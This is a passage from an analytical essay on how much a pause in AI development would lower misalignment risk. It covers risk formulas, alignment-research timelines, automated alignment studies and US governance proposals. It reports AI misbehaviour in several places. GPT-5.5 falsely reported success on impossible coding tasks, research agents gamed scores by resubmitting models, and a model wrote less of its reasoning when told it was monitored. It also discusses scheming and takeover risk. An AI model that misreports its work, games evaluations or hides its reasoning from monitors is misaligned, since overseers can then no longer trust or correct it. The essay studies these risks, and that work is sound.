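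The formula therefore supports a weaker conclusion than "short pauses do very little". An extra year lowers the risk about half as much with four problems as with one, and later years lower it more than the first. But the first year still helps, and the benefit of each additional year stops growing after ten years.

Gan's rule produces the same pattern when the danger is great enough. If there are four independent dangers like the one in the worked example, and researchers make equally fast progress on each, the total hazard is four times as large. The chance of avoiding all four is 0.4 percent without a pause, 10 percent with a one-year pause, 33 percent with two years, 50 percent with three and 58 percent with four. The second year raises the chance by more than twice as much as the first.

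Both sides can therefore be right, each about a different starting level of risk. If the danger is moderate, the first extra year probably helps the most. Someone who thinks humanity is almost certain to fail should expect the first year to help less than later ones. That gives very pessimistic people a reason to ask for long pauses, but they still have no reason to reject a short one.

Much also depends on whether the problems are separate. If researchers learned to build an AI whose advice people could trust, that AI might help solve the other problems, which would move the four-problem curve closer to the one-problem curve. If progress on one problem takes researchers away from the rest, the curve would be worse than the one the formula gives.

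Defenders of long pauses give two more reasons to expect later years to be valuable. The first is that people might learn to enhance human intelligence, and each new generation would then work faster. This matters only if the pause lasts for decades. The second is that humanity might come to understand the situation well enough to make a good decision about AI, and the last stretch of time before then would be very valuable. This could apply to a short pause too, but nobody knows how long reaching that understanding would take.

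### Estimates that combine time with political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described five situations, ordered by how much political will there is to reduce the risk. The paper's estimates are for whole situations rather than for a year of delay.

In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff. The AI Futures Project's proposal of the following year is also called Plan A and covers a similar period. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for a concentrated safety effort. In Plan C, the leading company is two to nine months ahead and spends that time on alignment before handing the work over to AI systems, quickly and perhaps clumsily. In Plan D, few people at the company care about the problem, and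 a small team has to do what it can with limited compute. In Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort, and the main task is to create more political will.

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. Plan A's ten years of delay explain only part of this 68-point difference, because countries that could agree on ten years of restraint would also spend far more on safety, control their developers more tightly, and take warnings more seriously. Some of the difference would remain even if Plan A lasted only two years, though the estimates don't show how much.

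Greenblatt's figures allow a rough comparison with Gan's. If all of the difference came from ten years of research at a constant rate, and waiting added no danger, m would be about 0.025. That is less than a third of Gan's figure, and it means a one-year pause would lower a 75 percent risk to about 64 percent. The effect of time would be smaller if political will explains part of the difference, but the first year could lower the risk by more than this average if research has diminishing returns. Greenblatt was not trying to estimate m, but the comparison shows that someone can expect a ten-year plan to end very safely without expecting a single year to halve the danger.

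Greenblatt also weighed how likely each situation is and concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. A much safer plan can still deserve less effort if there is little chance of bringing it about.

### A year or two, or many years

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers use the time to advance alignment. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

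Lifland, who wants many extra years, answered that the AI Futures Project does not think researchers are "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The group took into account what it calls the companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research with AI.

Some of this disagreement is about how much safety is enough. Amodei claimed that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland asked what would make it very small. In the worked example, a two-year pause lowers the risk from 75 to 24 percent. Both men could accept that result, because the reduction is large but the remaining risk is more than almost anyone would tolerate from any other technology.

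Reaching a "very small" risk also requires the current model to be safe enough to keep. With w at 0.01 and m at 0.086, even an endless pause leaves a risk of 11 percent. With Gan's lower starting hazard of 0.00235, a pause of about four years brings the risk down to 5 percent. But if research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the risk never quite falls to 5 percent. Small changes to inputs that nobody has measured can therefore determine whether a pause of a few years is enough or no pause is.

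The rest of the disagreement is real, because Amodei's November essay goes further and claims that the right choices can make the risks very small. thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. In thezvi's reading, Amodei has to believe that careful engineering and moderate caution are enough, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of racing at the frontier while setting a good example. thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence.

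Kokotajlo is less optimistic than his group's scenario might suggest. Rodriguez and Cox report that he thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months and probably not in the time available. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. Plan A therefore allows the pause to continue indefinitely past 2040 if alignment is still unsolved. MIRI goes further and proposes a halt that could last for decades.

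Nobody in this dispute has derived a number of years from data. Amodei works with current models every day and is well placed to know how much researchers can learn from them, but his company also profits from a conclusion that lets it keep building them. The AI Futures Project and MIRI have no such commercial interest, but they had already publicly committed to the view that the problem is very hard. The claim that an extra year is worth having if research makes even modest progress and existing models are fairly safe is much stronger than the claim that any particular number of years would be enough.

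### What waiting costs

Delay postpones whatever good AI would do. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins its case for slowing down with this drawback. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He still wants to slow down, partly because he expects progress to seem fast even at the slower pace.

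Customers would also lose some services, though perhaps not many. Gan calculates this loss for a policy in which the developer devotes all its compute to safety research for seven and a half months, then follows its original development schedule while still devoting much of its compute to safety. Customers lose about half the value of AI services over the first two years, but only about 4 percent over five years. On Gan's assumptions about research, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. A stricter version lowers the risk to 2 percent, but customers receive no services until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the five-year value.

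The lives lost during a delay are harder to weigh against the risk. Around 60 million people die each year, or about three quarters of 1 percent of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived. For someone who counts only people now alive, and counts them equally, a year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about three quarters of a percentage point.

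By that crude test, the worked example favours a pause of about five years. The first year lowers the risk by 32 points, the fifth by a little over one, and the sixth by less than half a point. If research were half as productive, the best pause would be about eight years, because more risk would remain after the early years. If the risk began at 5 percent and the current model were proportionally safer, the best pause would be about two years. If research achieved nothing, no pause would be worthwhile. The test assumes that superintelligence would cure everything immediately, so more realistic assumptions about medicine would justify longer pauses.

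Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses more elaborate models and favors less delay. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, because people would still die of old age and disease without it, whereas a roulette player can simply stop. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. His models allow for progress in safety, a better quality of life after superintelligence, and a preference for earlier benefits. In these models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for moving quickly.

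For many of the parameter values Bostrom tried, the best strategy was to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He favors a late pause because safety research may be more productive once researchers can study the system itself. Plan A would pause at a similar point, but for much longer. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

One critic replied that Bostrom underrates ordinary medicine. Bostrom does find that the best pause becomes somewhat longer if the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year once AGI exists, and he grants that effective treatments for ageing could push the best launch date back considerably. The critic objects that he never asks how likely medicine is to make such progress in the next 20 to 40 years without superintelligence. If such progress is likely, forgoing superintelligence is much less deadly than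 Bostrom's comparison to surgery implies, and young people in particular have less to gain from haste.

A larger objection is that Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. If humanity could otherwise survive for a very long time, nearly all the people a catastrophe would affect have not been born. Anyone who gives them much weight would accept many years of delay to lower the risk by a fraction of a percentage point. Bostrom's results show what people alive today would lose from delay, but leave open whether their interests should decide the matter.

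One opponent of delay argues that even a utilitarian who counts future lives has no automatic reason to put human survival first, because AI systems might replace humanity and have lives as valuable as human ones. He thinks the usual case for delay relies on an unstated preference for the human species. He accepts that the case works if those AI systems would not be conscious, or if misaligned AI would cause immense suffering. Many people would openly defend a preference for humans, since they care about their children and human civilisation for reasons that have little to do with maximising the total value of the future.

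## Whether alignment research can use the extra time

If more people could finish the same alignment research sooner, donors and companies could hire researchers instead of waiting for governments to slow AI down. But some research steps have to happen in order, and hiring does little to shorten those.

### Serial and parallel research

Parallel research can be split into pieces that people work on at the same time. If researchers want to stop a model from agreeing with whatever its users believe, ten teams can test ten training methods in the same week. In serial research, each step depends on the one before.

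The development of debate, an alignment technique, is an example of serial work. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and others proposed having AI systems argue about a question, so that a human judge would need to settle only one decisive point. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* lists debate among the ideas that began as theory and became easier to test as models improved. A larger team in 2018 could not have experimented on models that did not exist yet. Irving now works at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, where he co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper says that debate still has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

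*A note about differential technological development* contains a toy model of research that can and can't be done in parallel. Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 researcher-years, where one researcher-year is one person's full-time research for a year. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish that part in five years. The other 100 make up four lines of work that each take 25 years from start to finish, so hiring more people can't get the whole job done in under 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer would therefore be fatal, even if doing so also completed all 900 researcher-years of parallel work.

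In this version of the model, the field already has enough people. Aschenbrenner estimated that it had about 300 in 2023, and it probably has more now. But the post describes a less efficient field as more realistic. That field would need 1,800 people for ten years, because only a tenth of them do the job correctly, and only half the time. At that rate, 300 people would need 60 years for the parallel part alone, so the field would be short of both people and time.

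The toy model gives little support to short delays, although people often cite serial research as an argument for delay. If AGI is three years away and the longest line of work takes 25 years, a two-year delay would still leave that work unfinished. The case for a short delay depends on uncertainty about how long the longest line will take. If it were equally likely to take any length of time up to 25 years, each extra year would raise the chance of finishing before AGI by four percentage points.

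Some forum writers add that skilled newcomers rarely speed up existing work, because the most original of them start new directions. This can still help if a few ideas are far better than the rest, because more attempts raise the chance of finding one. A commenter who simulated this found that the best result improved roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. However, each attempt takes a minimum amount of time.

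Another commenter cares more about the amount of good research than about calendar time, and would rather have ten million researchers for 30 years than ten researchers for 3,000 years. But the first option provides ten thousand times as many researcher-years, so even someone who thinks most alignment work has to be done in sequence could prefer it.

### Whether early research is wasted

Until dangerous models exist, alignment researchers have to guess what they will be like, and their results may not apply if they guess wrong about how developers will build them. The commenter who thought a year's delay in 2003 would have been wasted considered a pause on training giant models the worst kind of delay, because it keeps researchers from testing their ideas on stronger systems. Delaying deployment instead would at least let them study a stronger system.

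Anyone who accepts this still has to say when "early" ends. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* proposed counting from the moment researchers understand the basic shape of the technology that will lead to AGI. He guessed that each doubling of the time between that moment and strong superintelligence could be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the future. By this standard, 2003 was too early to start counting, but 2026 is not too early if dangerous AI develops from today's language models, as most people with short timelines expect.

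A recent experiment also suggests that early work keeps some of its value. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that correct known faults in language models. The agents relied heavily on published human work. For sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, 98 percent of their methods built on a technique from 2023. Without the initial literature review, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29.4 percent with it. This comparison is only suggestive because it rests on one run of each kind. The agents also needed benchmarks (standard tests) to measure their progress, which people had to build first.

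Most of this earlier work was only a few years old, and the researchers could already experiment on language models. It is therefore good evidence for the value of research done in 2023 but weak evidence for the value of theory written before such models existed. Debate is a better example of theory that researchers could later use, though they still haven't made it work for the hardest cases.

Training alignment researchers also takes years. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback. Developers need these examples and this feedback to train AI systems to do alignment research, so a shortage of experienced people now could hold back automated research later.

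### What researchers could study during a pause

If a pause froze models at their current level, researchers would still have plenty to do. Bowkis and colleagues list about ten projects, most of which test whether people can check work that is too hard for them to judge directly. Testing a checking method requires problems with known answers. Researchers could give non-experts a task that an expert can mark, and see which methods help them most. They could also give an agent the records of a research project that finished after the model's training data ends, and compare how the agent continues the project with how the original team did. A pause would make the second kind of test easier, because new results would keep appearing while the model's knowledge stayed the same.

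In another of their projects, one team instructs an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them. Researchers could also study what happens inside existing models. Carlsmith thinks a very large amount of such work could plausibly do a lot to show when people should trust an AI whose answers they can't check.

Much of this work needs little compute. For each method in their experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. By MIRI's estimates, each run was about a five-thousandth of the size at which developers would need permission under its draft treaty. Other work would be harder to fit under strict limits. Carlsmith warns that if the first stage of training produces models with hidden goals, researchers may have to try many versions of that stage, which quickly becomes expensive. If AI systems are to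 do most of the research, a pause agreement would also have to let researchers use capable models and enough chips to run them.

A pause would be especially useful for slow experiments. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures appear only when an agent works for days, and that researchers will need many long runs to observe them reliably. Extra chips let researchers do more runs at once but don't shorten a five-day run. But experiments on a frozen model can't reveal failures that appear only in a more capable one.

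### What automated researchers can do so far

According to *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, the safety plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both rely on AI to do much of the alignment research for more advanced AI. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how well agents do research and got very different results.

Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at or with Anthropic, chose ten faults that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on small models and shared their results. The researchers rejected any method that clearly made the model less capable, and they hid one benchmark from the agents to check whether the improvement was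 real. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The human comparison involved 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

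This comparison favoured the agents, because the people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct contest, and they note that researchers at the leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better. The cost is easier to compare. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use and a person $150, so five agents could work for two days for less than one researcher's eight-hour day, excluding the chips for training.

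In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This test is closer to what the companies' plans require, because a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. But the two models were only two points apart on an index of general capability, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

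Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a less well-defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other how to detect when new data differ from a model's usual data. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write its own paper. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

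The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but had made poor decisions about what to do with it. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small or weak tests. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A separate AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work. Each agent finished with more than half its model budget unspent.

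Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. The two studies are compatible because agents do well when a benchmark measures their progress and poorly when they have to decide for themselves what counts as an answer, as they would in much of alignment research.

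### Why AI researchers would still need time

Carlsmith wants to automate alignment research because human researchers are slow and scarce, and because AI may soon speed up the work of making models more capable. His first goal is an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best people. He argues that building one can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could do that research too. He also argues that having one would make the rest of the work much faster.

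He still considers extra time extremely valuable, because capability research would be speeding up as well. A simple calculation supports his view. Suppose developers working at today's speed would take ten months to reach the next dangerous level of capability. The table shows how much alignment research people and AI systems would complete before then, in months of work at today's speed.

| Speed of alignment research | Speed of capability research | Done without a pause | Done with a one-month pause |
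|---|---|---|---|
| As today | As today | 10 months | 11 months |
| 10 times | 10 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 5 times | 10 times | 5 months | 10 months |
| 2 times | 10 times | 2 months | 4 months |

If AI speeds up alignment and capability research equally, alignment researchers are no further ahead when the next capability level arrives, and they are further behind if it speeds up capability research more. But in every automated case, a one-month pause doubles the amount of alignment research done before that level, whereas today it would add a tenth. Automation therefore makes each month of a pause more valuable, as long as the pause stops capability research and lets alignment research continue.

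If people spend a fifth of a project's time on judgements that AI agents can't make, agents can make the project at most five times as fast, even if they do everything else instantly. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers similar limits on AI research in general. If extra AI researchers soon get in each other's way, progress accelerates more slowly, and if the limit is strict enough, it may never become explosive. Such limits would give alignment researchers more time only if they also applied to capability research.

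A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* concluded that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. He argued that companies can ultimately measure capability by revenue and can try again after a failed project. To assess alignment, they have to rely on human judgement, which may be wrong, and one failure could be final.

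Companies also have to be willing to pay for alignment research. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* questions whether they will spend their resources on it once they have such AI. The low cost of the agents in the Anthropic study is encouraging, but experiments that last for days on the largest models would cost far more.

### Telling real progress from convincing work

A large amount of automated research could make people more confident without making AI safer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work. Researchers can't safely give a very capable model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to measure something else, such as its honesty in tests, and judge how much that reveals about what it would do. People are bad at such judgements, and developers train AI systems to produce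 work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss.

The second difficulty is combining the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). To put numbers on their example, suppose the model is scheming and each paper has a 50 percent chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong about once in a thousand cases. But if they all rely on the same assumption, and a 10 percent chance that it's false means a 10 percent chance that they all miss the scheming, all ten will be wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Papers written by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share a mistake.

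In most sciences, later results expose earlier mistakes, but in alignment research a company might deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error. Current models already produce misleading work on hard tasks. When developers gave GPT-5.5 impossible coding tasks, it falsely reported success in 29 percent of cases. In the Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a better score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

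Carlsmith's main reply is that much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where researchers can test a claim by running another experiment and people have a good record of judging the work. He worries more about what he calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing, as in philosophy. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for checking conceptual research. He also expects companies to spend heavily on ways to check AI's work, because they need them in medicine, business and capability research too.

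The reviews that Kirgis and colleagues collected are somewhat reassuring, because experts easily recognised bad work. But those experts had spent months answering the same questions themselves. Nobody will have done that for most of what automated researchers produce, and better agents will make mistakes that are harder to spot.

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis's group on much of what to do next. Both want better ways to break hard judgements into easier ones, and a better understanding of when an AI that does well on checkable tasks will also do well on others. These methods take time to develop and test, and developers need them before they hand alignment research over to AIs. If the methods aren't ready by then, developers will have to choose between waiting and trusting work they can't check.

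### The view that the problem needs decades

MIRI expects alignment to take far more than a few years. Its paper *The Problem* calls the odds of successfully aligning superintelligence "extraordinarily low" if anyone builds it within a decade. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively.

Their first reason is that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts a network until it behaves well, but nobody understands in detail how the resulting network works or can give it a chosen goal. MIRI compares training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led people to good food but now leads them to junk food. In the same way, a trained AI may pursue a goal that matched its developers' aims only under training conditions.

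Their other main reason is that many of the problems don't appear in weaker models, which adds to Yudkowsky's worry about having to succeed on the first try. If this is right, experiments on frozen models are less useful than they seem, and a short pause helps mainly if it leads to a longer one.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's best-known advocates of a halt, think that even the most brilliant people alive aren't capable enough to solve alignment. They would use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the enhanced people. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods and use them to produce enhanced people, who would then have to do the research at the speed of a biological brain. Copying a human brain in software could be faster in the end, but fewer than 500 people work directly on it, and he thinks capable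 automated alignment researchers will probably come sooner. He adds that enhanced humans might seek power for themselves.

Carlsmith agrees that building superintelligence safely probably requires a much deeper understanding than anyone has now, but he doubts that most of that understanding has to come from untestable theory. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, and physicists could test its predictions. Engineers learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors largely from work that experiments could confirm. The comparison with rockets is weaker on MIRI's second point, because rocket engineers could learn from explosions.

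The companies' answer is to move in small steps, so that each model is only slightly more capable than the one that helped align it. MIRI expects new problems to appear along the way, and success with today's models can't rule that out. Carlsmith thinks automated research is worth pursuing even if MIRI is right, because it could produce evidence of the problem's difficulty that would help persuade people to accept a much longer halt.

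## What governance changes besides the date

Alignment research lowers the risk from AI only where developers use its results. Governance affects whether they do, what outsiders can learn about a model, and who can stop one. Improvements in any of these can make AI safer without delaying it much, but badly designed rules can increase the danger.

### An alignment method that costs 10 percent more

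Suppose researchers discover a method that makes a model much less likely to turn against people but raises the compute needed to develop it by 10 percent. Gan assumes that research speed depends on the square root of compute, so a company using the method would work a little under 5 percent more slowly. An 18-month takeoff would last nearly four weeks longer if the company never made up the lost time, but its compute keeps growing in Gan's model, which cuts the delay to about two weeks. A delay that short hardly matters to the world, but it might matter to a company whose rivals are a few months behind and don't use the method.

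Suppose five companies are building such models. Each has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it uses ordinary methods and a 2 percent chance if it uses the new method. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes the companies' failures are independent.

| Companies that use the method | Chance that at least one causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| One | 36% |
| Three | 24% |
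| Four | 17% |
| All five | 10% |

If only the most careful company adopts the method, the risk falls by about 5 percentage points. A rule that made the other four adopt it would lower the risk by another 26 points, but would achieve nothing if nobody had discovered the method. If two of the five companies were in a country without the rule, the risk would still be at least 24 percent.

Companies might adopt it voluntarily, especially if it also made models more useful to customers. Amodei counts on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition pushes others to copy it. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in it. thezvi likes the idea but worries that some candidates cite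 the practice mainly to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence by racing there itself.

AI companies have yet to adopt many of each other's best safety practices. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic has the highest score, 35 percent, in ratings by SaferAI, an organisation that evaluates companies' risk management. A company that adopted every best practice already found in the industry would score 59 percent. This gap suggests that companies could improve their risk management a good deal without new research, though the scores don't measure how safe the models are.

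The five companies could also agree to pay the extra 10 percent, but American competition law might make this difficult. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat an agreement between AI companies to slow down as a deal to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. An agreement to use a costlier method might raise similar questions, whereas a law requiring that method would not depend on a private deal.

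Liability gives companies another reason to adopt the method, since preventing harm could save them from having to pay for it. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if they comply with AI safety laws. He doesn't think liability is enough, and for the worst outcomes it clearly isn't, because no company could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe.

### What outsiders can find out

A government can't require a safety method if it doesn't know which methods work or whether companies use them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma, because early rules may lock in bad policies but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, but it requires them to disclose the supporting evidence and lets government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar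 frameworks. These laws do little to slow companies down, but they produce information that later, stricter laws will need.

Companies can comply with a disclosure law without revealing much. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another as its actual policy.

Outside auditors could make this harder. In June 2026, Representative Trahan and Republican Representative Jay Obernolte circulated a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Each violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day. But the auditors would check whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a company with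 a weak plan could pass easily.

Embedded evaluators can examine more than a company's plan. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what METR publishes, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have much less freedom to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

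Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company says evaluators need independence from the company, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and enough expertise to notice when a test fails, for example because a model is pretending to be aligned. The comparison is weakest on independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike banks, choose who examines them.

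Even excellent access may not settle whether a model is safe. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in one of OpenAI's own tests, misaligned behaviour fell from 18.8 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 percent with Astra. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and 80,000 Hours adds that the model wrote down much less of it when told that somebody was reading. An outsider who saw only the test result would conclude that Astra was much safer than its predecessor, but the monitoring problems make that less certain.

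### Who may stop a model

The testers who couldn't determine whether Astra was safe had no authority to stop its release. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that safety shouldn't depend on which chief executive is in charge. In June, Trump signed an executive order creating a process for companies to share models with the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the process as voluntary.

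Giving somebody the power to block a model also settles who is responsible for deciding. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes policymakers who think the companies have AI under control and people in the industry who think regulation will fix the problem. If each group waits for the other, a dangerous model can be released even though nearly everybody wants someone to stop it.

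In June, Amodei called for a regulator like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. By November he wanted the government to be able to stop training and internal use as well. That matters because a model can help build its successor, or escape, before any customer uses it. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a similar power, along with a legal duty of care for AI companies.

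The wording of such a law can make it largely ineffective. Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI as saying that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed was an industry draft from October. It would have let the government block models only if they posed imminent catastrophic harm. An agency that had Astra's test results but no proof of danger probably could not have used that power. Bullock liked Amodei's essay but said the company should be judged by its lobbying.

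### Whether a ban could be permanent

A lasting ban on superintelligence would prevent the danger instead of postponing it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to impose one. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying such a system. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

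The bill would also temporarily pause the development of less powerful systems. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover models trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Companies could not train or modify such models, or deploy any they had not yet released. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the rules under which development could resume, and companies would then need its permission to develop and deploy these models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order dangerous models disconnected from the internet or disabled.

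Both versions of the bill are still in committee, and Trump opposes far milder rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing in the then-Republican Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The incoming Democratic majorities improve its chances of a vote more than its chances of becoming law.

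If a superintelligence ban did pass, it would be hard to repeal. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that lifting the ban would require another act of Congress, so either chamber could block repeal. A ban that held for several years might also weaken its opponents, as investors and researchers moved to other work.

But a ban can fail without anyone repealing it. The department would adjust the 10^25 threshold every year, which could keep the limit strict as algorithms improve or let an unsympathetic administration loosen it. Officials and courts would also have to decide what counts as a "broad range" of tasks in the definition of superintelligence, since current models already match people at many tasks. And an American ban doesn't bind other countries, which would eventually catch up while it was in force, so the bill also makes a worldwide ban the aim of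 US foreign policy.

Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes demanding that one country stop regardless of what others do. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi reports Alexander's argument that such demands could reduce the chances of survival if no global agreement follows. thezvi replies that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop, and thinks the two positions differ less in practice than they seem to.

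No legislature can guarantee a permanent ban, but a ban could still last much longer than the "few years at most" of the original argument. With a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, a ban would have a 60 percent chance of surviving ten years and an 8 percent chance of surviving fifty. If the annual chance of collapse were 1 percent, those figures would be 90 and 61 percent. Nobody knows the real rate, and a ban in one country alone would protect people only until somebody elsewhere built what it prohibits.

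### What should end a pause

A pause with a fixed end date expires whether or not anyone has made AI safer, and companies can prepare to race again on that day. If a pause has no stated end, opponents have reason to fear that it will last forever, and researchers don't know what they would have to show to end it. If the end depends on evidence of safety, companies that want to resume have a reason to fund the research that would produce that evidence.

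The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end once the new department was fully staffed and had established its safety rules. These conditions are easy to check, but they measure whether the government is ready, not whether alignment researchers have learned anything. A president could end the pause sooner by staffing the department quickly and writing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The ban on superintelligence would remain in force after the pause, with no condition for lifting it.

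Lifland wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, which is close to MIRI's condition that experts agree on a method. Such a condition addresses the danger itself, but somebody has to decide when confidence is high enough. The companies have billions of dollars at stake in that decision. A panel of experts could decide instead, but the choice of experts may determine the answer, since Amodei's colleagues and MIRI's researchers would probably disagree about the same evidence.

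### How rules can make things worse

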